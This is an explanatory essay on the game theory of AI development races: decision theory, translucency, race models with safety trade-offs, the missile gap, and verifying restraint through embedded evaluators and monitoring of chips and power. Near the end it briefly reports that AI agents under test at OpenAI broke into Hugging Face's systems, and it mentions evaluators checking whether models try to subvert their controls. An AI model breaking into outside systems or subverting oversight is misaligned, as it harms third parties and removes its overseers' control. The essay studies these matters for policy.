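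An evidential decision theorist replies that A can join the lucky group only by showing restraint. Leslie (1991) gives a version of this reply. He imagines a universe in which a perfect double in the other half does whatever he does, so he can get a bird there killed by throwing a stone at the corresponding bird here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is as good as real causation for getting things done. But his example depends on a double that cannot fail to do the same as him, and no company has a double like that.

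The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached a similar conclusion in *Scientific American* in 1983 without relying on a physical copy. He started from the idea that fully rational players in the same position must reach the same answer, as J. V. Howard also described, so they can rule out the outcomes in which they choose differently. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and since everyone prefers that all cooperate, cooperation is the correct answer. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and expect the others to do so too.

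Hofstadter also tested this by asking twenty friends to choose once between cooperating and defecting against all the others. He had picked them partly because he expected them to think clearly. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and nothing, as in the table here. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each cooperator faced five other cooperators and fourteen defectors.

The argument applies only to superrational players, so the experiment doesn't refute it, but the experiment is evidence against assuming that a rival is superrational. A needs to consider B's view of the boxes as well as its own. If B's directors are causal decision theorists in a prisoner's dilemma, they will race even if A's directors are not causal decision theorists, so A's estimate of u should be low.

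### Two companies that think alike

Suppose A and B hire from the same small pool of researchers, read the same safety results and answer to investors who want the same things. If A's directors are causal decision theorists, these similarities give them no reason to restrain in a prisoner's dilemma. They would need different payoffs or some way for their decision to influence B. If they are evidential decision theorists, they should restrain once they think 3u + 4v is above 5. If they are superrational, they should restrain provided that the two companies' situations are alike and B's directors are superrational too.

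The evidential case is weaker than the similarity of the companies suggests. Suppose both boards read the same alarming test results. A's alarm is good evidence that B is alarmed, but A's directors have that evidence before they vote, so the case depends on how much more evidence the vote itself provides about B. If the shared background already makes B 70% likely to restrain, A's vote might raise this to 75% if A restrains or lower it to 65% if A races. Then u is 0.75, v is 0.35 and the left side is 3.65, well short of 5. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, because an agent can feel its own inclination (the tickle) before it acts and so learns little from the act. The argument brings evidential decision theory closer to causal decision theory in most real cases.

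Two similar players can also match each other by both defecting. In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, the philosopher Christoph Schmidt-Petri observes that the symmetry of the prisoner's dilemma already implies that two payoff-maximising players will behave alike, so it is unsurprising when one predicts the other correctly. He holds that such players should take both boxes in a single round, and should take one box only if the problem repeats indefinitely. If two companies have responded to each other's releases with releases of their own for years, A has good grounds for a high estimate of v but has learned almost nothing about u, because it has never seen how B responds to restraint.

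Lewis adds in a footnote that two people can also be alike because they are prone to the same irrationality. Two companies could both hold back out of panic, or both race because their founders are overconfident. Either trait, if shared, would raise the probability that their decisions match as effectively as shared good sense.

Real developers also differ in ways that matter. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so the two companies share some intellectual history, but they have different owners and customers. A developer in the lead doesn't face the same decision as one six months behind. The argument also applies only while A doesn't know what B has done. Once A has seen B release its model, A's own decision can't be evidence about B's.

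### When B can notice what A intends

The dispute about boxes matters much less if A's decision can reach B before B acts. A causal decision theorist also counts that effect.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked what sort of player it would be best to become if others could partly see what sort one was. A straightforward maximizer always takes whichever action has the higher payoff at the time. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone it believes to be another constrained maximizer, if both gain by it, and otherwise defects. Let k be the share of constrained maximizers among the players one might meet. Let g be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and let e be the probability that a straightforward maximizer recognises a constrained one and exploits it. In all other meetings, both players race and get P.

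A constrained maximizer can then expect P + kg(R − P) − (1 − k)e(P − S). The middle term is what it gains by cooperating with its own kind and the last is what it loses to exploiters. A straightforward maximizer can expect P + ke(T − P), since its only extra gains come from fooling constrained players. Constraint pays better when

g/e > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − k)(P − S) / (k(R − P)).

With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, the right side is 2 + (1 − k)/2k. If half of the players are constrained, two constrained players must recognise each other at least 2.5 times as often as one of them is exploited. If only a tenth are constrained, the ratio must be at least 6.5. Even if almost all are constrained, it can't fall below 2. A program equilibrium is the ideal case, because the players can read each other's rules, so g can be 1 and e can be zero.

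Gauthier concluded that it can be rational to become a constrained maximizer, and that it is then rational to act as one. Many philosophers accept the first claim but reject the second. Once B has chosen restraint, A still gains 2 by racing, even if it was rational for A to become a constrained maximizer. A would do best if B mistook it for one. The inequality therefore applies best to companies that find it hard to change character, perhaps because many of their staff would resign over a broken promise.

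Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass took another route in 2013. They describe a player as translucent if others may notice when it changes its plans. Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma in its simplest form, where cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. Their player intends to cooperate and is considering a switch. It believes that:

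- the other player will cooperate with probability β (beta) if the first keeps to its plan;
- the other player will notice a switch with probability α (alpha), and will then defect too.

By cooperating, the player gets b with probability β and pays c for certain, so it can expect βb − c. By switching to defection it avoids paying c, but the other player now cooperates only if it was going to cooperate and also fails to notice. That has probability (1 − α)β, so defecting is worth (1 − α)βb. Cooperation is at least as good when βb − c ≥ (1 − α)βb, and cancelling βb from both sides leaves

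αβb ≥ c.

The player should cooperate if the benefit it would expect to lose through detection is at least as large as the cost of cooperating. If b is 4, c is 1 and β is 0.8, the player should cooperate when it thinks its chance of detection, α, is at least 31%. If α is zero, the condition fails and defection dominates as usual.

The running example doesn't reduce to a single b and c, because racing gains A 2 against a restrained rival but only 1 against a racing one. The same reasoning still works, with u = β and v = 1 − (1 − α)β. Putting these into the earlier inequality gives a minimum for α of (1 + β)/4β:

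| A's confidence that B will restrain (β) | Detection probability A must expect (α) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 33% | 100% |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, greater confidence that B would restrain made racing more tempting to A. Here it lowers the chance of detection needed for A to restrain, because A has more to lose by racing if B finds out. But if A thinks B is less than one-third likely to restrain, even certain detection won't make restraint worthwhile.

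Capraro and Halpern stress that the condition depends only on A's beliefs, not on what the other player would really do. They use this to explain why people cooperate in anonymous laboratory games. Players there can't read one another, but they bring habits and beliefs from daily life, where others often do see through them. In a later version of the paper, Capraro and Halpern (2016) add evidence that people overestimate how well others read them, and that liars think their lies are more obvious than they are. If executives make the same mistake, some of their restraint may come from an exaggerated fear of discovery, and they would lose that restraint if they knew better what rivals can see.

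The model has two limits that matter for developers. First, it assumes the player already intends to cooperate, so it explains why A might keep to a plan of restraint but not why A would adopt one. Second, α covers only detection that comes early enough for B to change its own choice. If A can decide on a release and carry it out the same night, α is close to zero, even if B learns everything the next morning.

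### How well people read their partners

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the best-known test in 1993. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes the design. Ninety-nine strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others for $3, $2, $1 or nothing. Anyone planning to defect therefore had a reason to seem cooperative. Afterwards each person privately chose how to play and predicted what each of the other two would do, which produced 198 predictions.

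About 74% of the choices were cooperative. Participants were right 81% of the time when they predicted cooperation and 57% of the time when they predicted defection. Overall, they were right about 76% of the time, which is above 5/7 (about 71%). But someone who predicted cooperation every time would have been right about 74% of the time, which is also above 5/7.

The comparison has to use u and v. The same figures imply that participants expected cooperation from 89% of the people who cooperated, but expected defection from only 40% of those who defected. Suppose B can predict A this well, and restrains exactly when it expects A to restrain. Then 3u + 4v is about 4.3, which is below 5. A can expect about 2.7 from restraint and 3.4 from racing, because B would fail to predict racing 60% of the time. The assumption that B restrains when it expects A to restrain also favors cooperation. In a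 prisoner's dilemma B gains by racing against a rival it expects to restrain, so B would have to be something like Gauthier's constrained maximizer to restrain instead.

Participants in later experiments showed less skill. Sparks and colleagues ran three experiments and combined the results with those of three earlier ones, including the 1993 study, for a total of about 700 participants and 1,400 predictions. Participants talked in groups of two to four for between 10 and 30 minutes. Skill was measured by an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a participant predicted cooperation when facing a cooperator with the odds when facing a defector. A ratio of 1 means no skill. The combined ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

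If participants misjudged cooperators and defectors at the same rate, a ratio of 2.19 would mean that they identified about 60% of each. Identifying 5/7 of each would require a ratio of 6.25. An unequal split of mistakes can lower the required ratio slightly, but restraint is never the better choice for A when the ratio is below about 5.9. The 1993 figures give a ratio of roughly 5.5, which is still too low. In the stag hunt, identifying 60% of each would be enough.

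The results varied a good deal between experiments. In the first of the three new ones, which had the largest groups, participants showed no skill at predicting. The few who already knew each other were right 70% of the time, which is almost 5/7 but below the 74.5% expected by chance. The third new experiment had the highest ratio of the three, 4.0, and was the only one of all six in which partners would learn each other's choices.

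Participants tended to overestimate how much others would cooperate. Sparks and colleagues suggest this might make sense if wrongly trusting a stranger usually does little harm compared with the benefit of gaining a new partner. For a frontier developer, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit. Sparks and colleagues also left out participants who had said they would defect, since partners always believed them. A company that announces it will race is similarly easy to predict, so the difficulty is in predicting companies that promise restraint.

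### From students to companies

Most of what people learn about each other in half an hour of conversation has no equivalent for a company. Someone who correctly judges that a chief executive intends to hold back a model may still mispredict the company, because the executive may lose the argument with the board or leave. Sparks and colleagues note that predictions seem to be worse when people judge each other from pictures or video instead of meeting, or when they don't know beforehand that they will play a game. Rival companies know they are competing, but much of what they learn about each other comes from prepared statements.

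The stakes and the players also differ. In 1993, about three in four students cooperated, each risking a dollar or two. Nobody knows how often developers would cooperate if it meant giving up months of progress, and a forecaster who used the students' rate would probably expect too much restraint. Training may also matter. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, argued that exposure to economists' model of self-interest can make people behave more selfishly, and directors and investors are more likely than most people to have had that exposure.

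Outside the laboratory, people can often drop a partner who exploits them. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes how this freedom gives people a reason to cooperate and to advertise that they do. A developer can refuse to share research with a rival it distrusts, but it can't choose whom it competes with.

Some differences make companies easier to predict than students. Companies leave written records, employ people who later work for competitors, and take months over decisions that a student makes in a minute. A rival with access to all this might do much better than 60%. The experiments suggest that it should focus on detecting defectors, since the students in 1993 missed three in five of them, and each percentage point added to v strengthens the case for restraint by a third more than a point added to u.

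## What happens when developers know how far ahead their rivals are

AI companies can usually learn how good a rival's models are more easily than what the rival will decide to do with them. In a stag hunt, a reliable forecast that the rival will hold back always favours holding back too. Information about the rival's capabilities can push a developer towards holding back or away from it, because it changes the payoffs the developer expects.

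In the stag hunt from the first section, A gets 4 if both developers restrain and 3 if it races alone. If A is 90% sure that B will restrain, restraint is worth 3.6 to A and racing 2.8. Suppose A learns that B's newest model has caught up with its own, and that this raises the payoff for racing alone to 5. Racing is then worth 4.6, so A races even though its forecast of B's choice hasn't changed. If A had learned instead that B was a year behind, the payoff for racing alone might have fallen, since A could expect to come first without racing.

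### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how knowing rivals' capabilities affects the risk of disaster. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of x − s builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

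A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − h, where h is the hostility between the teams, which the paper calls enmity. When h is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when h is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much dropping precautions can help a team. If µ is 10, most gaps in capability are larger than the one point that a team gains by dropping every precaution. If µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any fully careful team, however capable the careful team is.

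Armstrong and colleagues found the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. The simplest case has two teams.

Suppose first that neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. Both then choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth hs, so the team gains εhs/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

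s = µ/2h,

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, the same balancing gives

s = x/(1 + h),

again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk here, because lower safety costs a team something only if it wins, and a weak team seldom expects to win. The danger therefore comes from races in which both teams happen to be weak.

If both teams know both capabilities, what matters is the leader's advantage, Δ (delta). Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the other team has to set its own safety just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to that team. Losing is worth (1 − h)s. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − h)s, so the highest safety the leader can afford is

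s = Δ/h,

up to a maximum of 1. When h is 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader with an advantage of 1 or more can be completely safe. The danger now comes from close races.

In all three cases the more capable team wins, as it would have if both teams had taken every precaution, so cutting corners affects only how dangerous the winner's AI is.

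Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these figures:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Hostility (h) | Neither team knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

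Ignorance is always safest in this model. The paper's summary goes further and says that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other, but the first row is an exception. When hostility is moderate and capability matters little, the risk falls from 56% to 42% once the teams can see each other's capabilities. Openness becomes the more dangerous condition as µ grows, because the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/µ², while the chance that they are close together falls only as 1/µ.

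Lower hostility reduces the risk throughout, and more teams usually raise it. With µ = 2 and h = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60% if no team knows any capabilities, even its own, from 33% to 67% if each team knows only its own, and from 42% to 67% if every team knows all of them. But when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high, adding teams can lower the risk because a weak team is less likely to win.

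In equilibrium, each fully informed team correctly expects the other's safety level, but together they may still run a large risk. Accurate expectations don't help them because neither team's choice responds to what the other intends, whereas the readable programs and translucent players of the earlier sections allowed for such responses. If the leader decided to be more careful, the other team would overtake it rather than reciprocate.

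Armstrong and colleagues suggested that outsiders might encourage teams to share what they know when hostility and µ are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They added in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. They thought the teams of 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because each knew its own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's frontier developers know more, since they can compare their models on public tests.

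### When luck also decides the winner

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argue that research is less predictable than this. They kept most of the model but limited it to two players, which they call states, and let luck affect the result. If one state's score is higher than the other's by an amount z, its chance of winning is

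1/(1 + e^(−dz)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and d is the decisiveness of the race. At d = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at d = 1, 73% at d = 5 and 98% at d = 20. As d grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues with two teams.

Decisiveness is low when researchers don't yet know which of many ideas will work, and high when the new technology extends known methods. If AI companies can get better results mainly by training larger models with familiar methods, their race is probably quite decisive. If progress depends on an idea nobody has had yet, a company that is behind has a better chance.

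Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three conditions:

- **Unknown capabilities.** Both states choose the same safety level. Each has an even chance of being the weaker one and can't tell whether cutting corners would help it, so neither takes much risk.
- **Private capabilities.** The weaker a state knows itself to be, the more risk it takes. It can't see whether its rival is far ahead, so it may go on cutting corners in a race it has almost no chance of winning.
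- **Public capabilities.** Evenly matched states take the most risk, because a little extra speed could change the result. States that are far apart can both afford to be careful.

They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that hostility makes the race more dangerous and that states that know nothing run no more risk than states that know only their own capability. They differ on whether it is better for capabilities to be public or private. With µ = 1.44 and h = 0.9, public knowledge is safer when d is below about 6 and more dangerous when d is higher. At d = 6, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Above that point, the advantage of secrecy may not be large. For the same values of µ and h, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which leave out luck, put the risk at about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

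The switch happens because luck has two effects. It gives the weaker state a better chance of winning, which is dangerous because weaker states are often less careful. It also reduces the advantage of cutting corners, which makes every state more careful. When capabilities are public, close rivals raise their safety quickly as luck becomes more important, because small differences in speed matter most in an even race. When capabilities are private, states respond more slowly, and the weak ones keep taking risks.

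Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge helps early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the end. If they are right, the case for showing rivals one's progress weakens just as the systems become most dangerous. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can increase risk by making a race look more decisive than it is.

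The results get worse if the loser's work can also cause a disaster, as a second company's AI presumably could. When the loser's precautions count for half of overall safety and h is 1, two states that know nothing about capabilities choose half the safety level they would otherwise have chosen (unless the maximum level of 1 limits their choice). Each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. A state that minds disaster less also makes its rival less careful.

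Other models produce different results for large leads. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe work by the same three researchers in which a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. A company that sees a rival's victory as a catastrophe may therefore become more reckless when it learns it is far behind.

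These results also depend on whether competitors can respond to each other's choices. Each state in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model chooses its safety level once, so it can't slow down for as long as its rival does and speed up if the rival breaks away. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do this, and hidden progress makes pacing harder for them to sustain. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that information may do more good where agreements are possible. For frontier developers, then, the value of openness depends partly on whether they have an agreement it would help enforce, because without one, learning that a rival is close mainly gives them a reason to hurry.

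### An experiment in which everyone could see the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han, tested how people behave when they can see exactly where they stand in a race. Between June 2024 and July 2025, the researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and 340 finished. Their average age was 28, and 44% were from South Africa. Each played a company racing against one other company.

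In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After each round they saw both players' choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

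From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 58% of the time. The rate was 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. The results about rivals and race position come from analyses the researchers chose afterwards.

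In those analyses, a player whose rival had just chosen the unsafe option had 1.8 to 2.4 times the odds of choosing it too, depending on the statistical model. Some of this increase may come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout. In an analysis that allows for differences between pairs, the odds ratio is about 1.3 for a player who had just played safe, and is not quite statistically significant.

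Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, but this evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both had played safe, each extra step of lead multiplied a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option by about 0.74, which would lower a 58% chance to 51%. The effect is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis excludes players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option, leaders took slightly more risk according to the estimates.

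The rules also gave laggards a reason other than fear to take risks. Unsafe development paid 1.4 units more in every round, whatever the rival did, and only winners could suffer a setback. A player who expected to lose could therefore collect the extra money at no risk. A company that is behind in AI has no such protection, because a disaster would hurt it whether it or the leader caused it. Every player could also see the whole race, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the players' positions would have made them more careful.

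### Why both all-safe and all-unsafe play can last

Fernández Domingos and Han also worked out what players should do if each has to choose one option for the whole race, which lasts nine rounds on average. As before, two safe players each expect 59 units (half the prize plus 1 per round), and two unsafe players each expect 68 times their chance of avoiding a setback. If only one is unsafe, that player wins and expects 121.6 multiplied by the same chance, while the safe player gets 5.4. With a maximum risk of 60%, the chance of avoiding a setback is 40% and the payoffs are:

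| | B always safe | B always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A always safe** | 59, 59 | 5.4, 48.6 |
| **A always unsafe** | 48.6, 5.4 | 27.2, 27.2 |

This game is a stag hunt. A does better by playing safe if B plays safe (a payoff of 59 rather than 48.6), and better by playing unsafe if B plays unsafe (27.2 rather than 5.4). A should play safe if it is at least 68% sure that B will.

All-safe and all-unsafe play are both equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 0.515 and 0.921, because neither player gains by switching alone. Below 0.515, a player can gain by turning on a safe rival, since 121.6 times its chance of keeping its winnings is more than the 59 it gets if both stay safe. Above 0.921, all-unsafe play is no longer an equilibrium, since 68 times that chance is less than the 5.4 a player gets by staying safe and losing. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is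 between 0.132 and 0.515, and a Deadlock below 0.132.

The safe equilibrium disappears if players can respond to each other during the race. Suppose A plays unsafe once and then copies B's last move, while B always plays safe. A wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, A faces only a 10% chance of a setback because it made just one unsafe choice in nine. Unconditional safety is therefore never an equilibrium in the researchers' larger game, which adds two copying strategies, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, the only equilibria are for both players to start unsafe, whether they then stay unsafe or copy each other. When it is 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and then copy each other.

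A player who can see the score can win by cheating very little, since a small lead is enough. If a frontier developer restrains itself unconditionally and publishes its progress, rivals can likewise see exactly how little they need to speed up to get ahead.

### The missile gap

Rivals often have to guess each other's capabilities, and some have a reason to mislead. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country's factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as an attempt to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete, so that it would give up the race and yield to Soviet demands.

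The US Air Force already believed something similar. By 1957, it privately estimated that the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental missiles and could have hundreds of them as early as 1959. (The paper's source is a book by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner.) Americans came to call the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. The United States tested its own first intercontinental missile in 1958 and built more as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had 40 of these missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4.

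Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the American response with their private-information case. The United States couldn't see Soviet capabilities, believed itself weak and took more risk. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing its capabilities.

The years after 1961 fit this explanation less well. By then the United States knew that it was far ahead, and in the model a leader with a large, visible advantage can relax. But the United States kept building, and had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. The false estimate may have started a programme that later continued for other reasons, or the United States may have wanted a large force anyway.

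The Soviet Union also launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority. After the launch he made it urgent, and the first American satellite followed four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this as their example of public information speeding up a close race. The Soviet Union made its false boast in the same month as the launch, so it is hard to say how much of the American missile programme was due to each.

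An AI company might exaggerate its progress to impress investors or discourage competitors. In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. This episode, known as the missile gap, suggests that competitors who believe an exaggeration may speed up instead, and that they may not slow down again when they learn the truth.

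## What makes a developer's choices visible to its rivals

A developer whose rival has promised restraint has to find out whether the rival is keeping the promise while there is still time to respond, and the rival has to expect the developer to find out in time. The United States took about four years to learn that it was well ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles, and a developer can't wait that long.

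### How late a discovery can come

A and B play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) once a month, with no fixed end. Each multiplies next month's payoff by δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, the following month's by δ², and so on. Both restrain until one discovers that the other has raced, after which both race permanently. The detection lag, k, is the number of months a developer can race before its rival finds out and responds.

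If A keeps restraining, it gets 3 every month. If it breaches, it gets 5 for k months and 1 in every month after that. Adding up the weighted payoffs, restraint is at least as good for A when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. The left side is the weight A puts on the month when B responds, so A must value that month at least half as much as the present one. This requires a δ of at least 0.50 if the lag is one month, 0.79 if it is three and 0.89 if it is six.

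By commercial standards these figures are lenient. A developer with a δ of 0.89 values a payoff a year away at only a quarter of the same payoff today, and a bank that felt this way would charge 300% interest. Few companies are so impatient. But δ also has to include the chance that there will be no next month to care about, because one developer may by then have a lead that ends the contest. Suppose a developer discounts the future by only 1% a month, and the contest has some fixed chance of ending each month, after which neither side gets anything more. Restraint then survives only if that chance is low enough:

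| Detection lag | Lowest δ that supports restraint | Highest monthly chance of the contest ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.50 | 49% |
| 3 months | 0.79 | 20% |
| 6 months | 0.89 | 10% |

The last column is probably too optimistic. It assumes that a breach doesn't make the contest more likely to end, but A might breach in order to end it. If five months of racing alone would give A a lead that B could never close, and B needs six months to notice, B would notice too late for its threat to deter A, whatever δ is. A higher payoff from racing alone also shortens the lag at which restraint can last. If that payoff were 9 instead of 5, the right side would rise to 0.75 and a six-month lag would require a δ of 0.95.

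In the stag hunt, T is lower than R, so the right side is negative and restraint holds at any δ once each developer expects it of the other. Faster discovery still makes restraint less risky to try, because a developer that restrains itself alone gets 0 a month instead of 1 until it finds out that its rival isn't doing the same.

### False alarms

So far we have assumed that B learns the truth about A's choice after a delay, but real evidence is often ambiguous. If B sees a jump in electricity use at A's data centres, A might be training a forbidden model or just serving more customers.

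Suppose that each month an alarm goes off with probability w if one developer has raced and with probability f if neither has. Either way, both race for good after an alarm. By racing for a month, A gains 2 immediately and raises the chance of an alarm by w − f. An alarm costs A the future benefit of the agreement, which is worth 2 a month for as long as it would have lasted. With the payoffs above, A does better to restrain when

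δ ≥ 1/(1 + w − 2f).

If the alarm catches half of all breaches each month and never goes off by mistake, δ must be at least 0.67. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, δ must be at least 0.71, and with a 20% chance, at least 0.91. At 25%, no δ below 1 is high enough. A monitor that often raises false alarms can therefore be worse than one that misses many breaches. The agreement fails, however patient the developers are, unless an alarm is more than twice as likely after a breach as after restraint.

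Even an agreement that passes this test can collapse by accident. With a 5% monthly chance of a false alarm, it has a 54% chance of lasting a year. The developers could instead respond to an alarm by racing for a set time and then trying again, but the racing must last long enough to deter a breach. In this game, even with perfect evidence after one month, one month of racing is never enough, and two months are enough only if δ is at least 0.62.

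### Evaluators inside the company

Someone who works inside a developer could notice a change of plan before the training run starts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he heads, to giving outside assessors ongoing access like that of employees. The assessors would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing. He compares it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

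OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to match the commitment. Two months later the two companies had done quite different things.

In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public but may not reveal what they cover.

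METR had worked under tighter terms before. When it published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post (METR, 2026).

OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the systems that control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will examine the company's tests of trained models, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

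ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the assessors will see, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models from different stages of training. Critics say this is far less access than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four firms seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

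The purpose of the assessments matters more to a rival than their depth. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but observes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A rival deciding whether to hold back needs that check. METR could assess one reinforcement learning run thoroughly without learning that OpenAI had started another, and a team that leaves after four months can't see what happens afterward. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones rivals know least about.

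The companies also choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that no embedded evaluator should have other significant business with the company it assesses. A rival would have reason to discount a favorable assessment from a developer's business partner. Governments could set some of these terms by law, but so far the arrangements are voluntary.

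Outside investigators are also limited by their time on site. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site in total and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. A permanent team could have started with some knowledge of the systems.

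An evaluator with Anthropic's terms might learn of a change of plan within days, but rivals would learn of it only when the evaluator told them, and evaluators mostly publish finished assessments. METR lists two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November, and a May review of a February report, a lag of roughly two to three months. To support a promise of restraint, an evaluator would also need permission to announce promptly that a paused run had restarted. The announcement could be one sentence long and reveal no trade secret.

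Evaluators who hold several companies' secrets become targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Chips, power and buildings

Rivals can observe some things without anyone's permission. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them, cooling and a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to find data centres that a country hasn't declared, including satellite and infrared images, parts suppliers' public statements and private records, and inspections of suspect sites. Security cameras inside known data centres could help show that nobody has moved or tampered with the chips.

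The proposals are about treaties between states, and companies can use only some of them. OpenAI can buy satellite pictures of a competitor's construction site and talk to the suppliers they share, but it can't send inspectors unless the competitor consents or a government acts for both companies.

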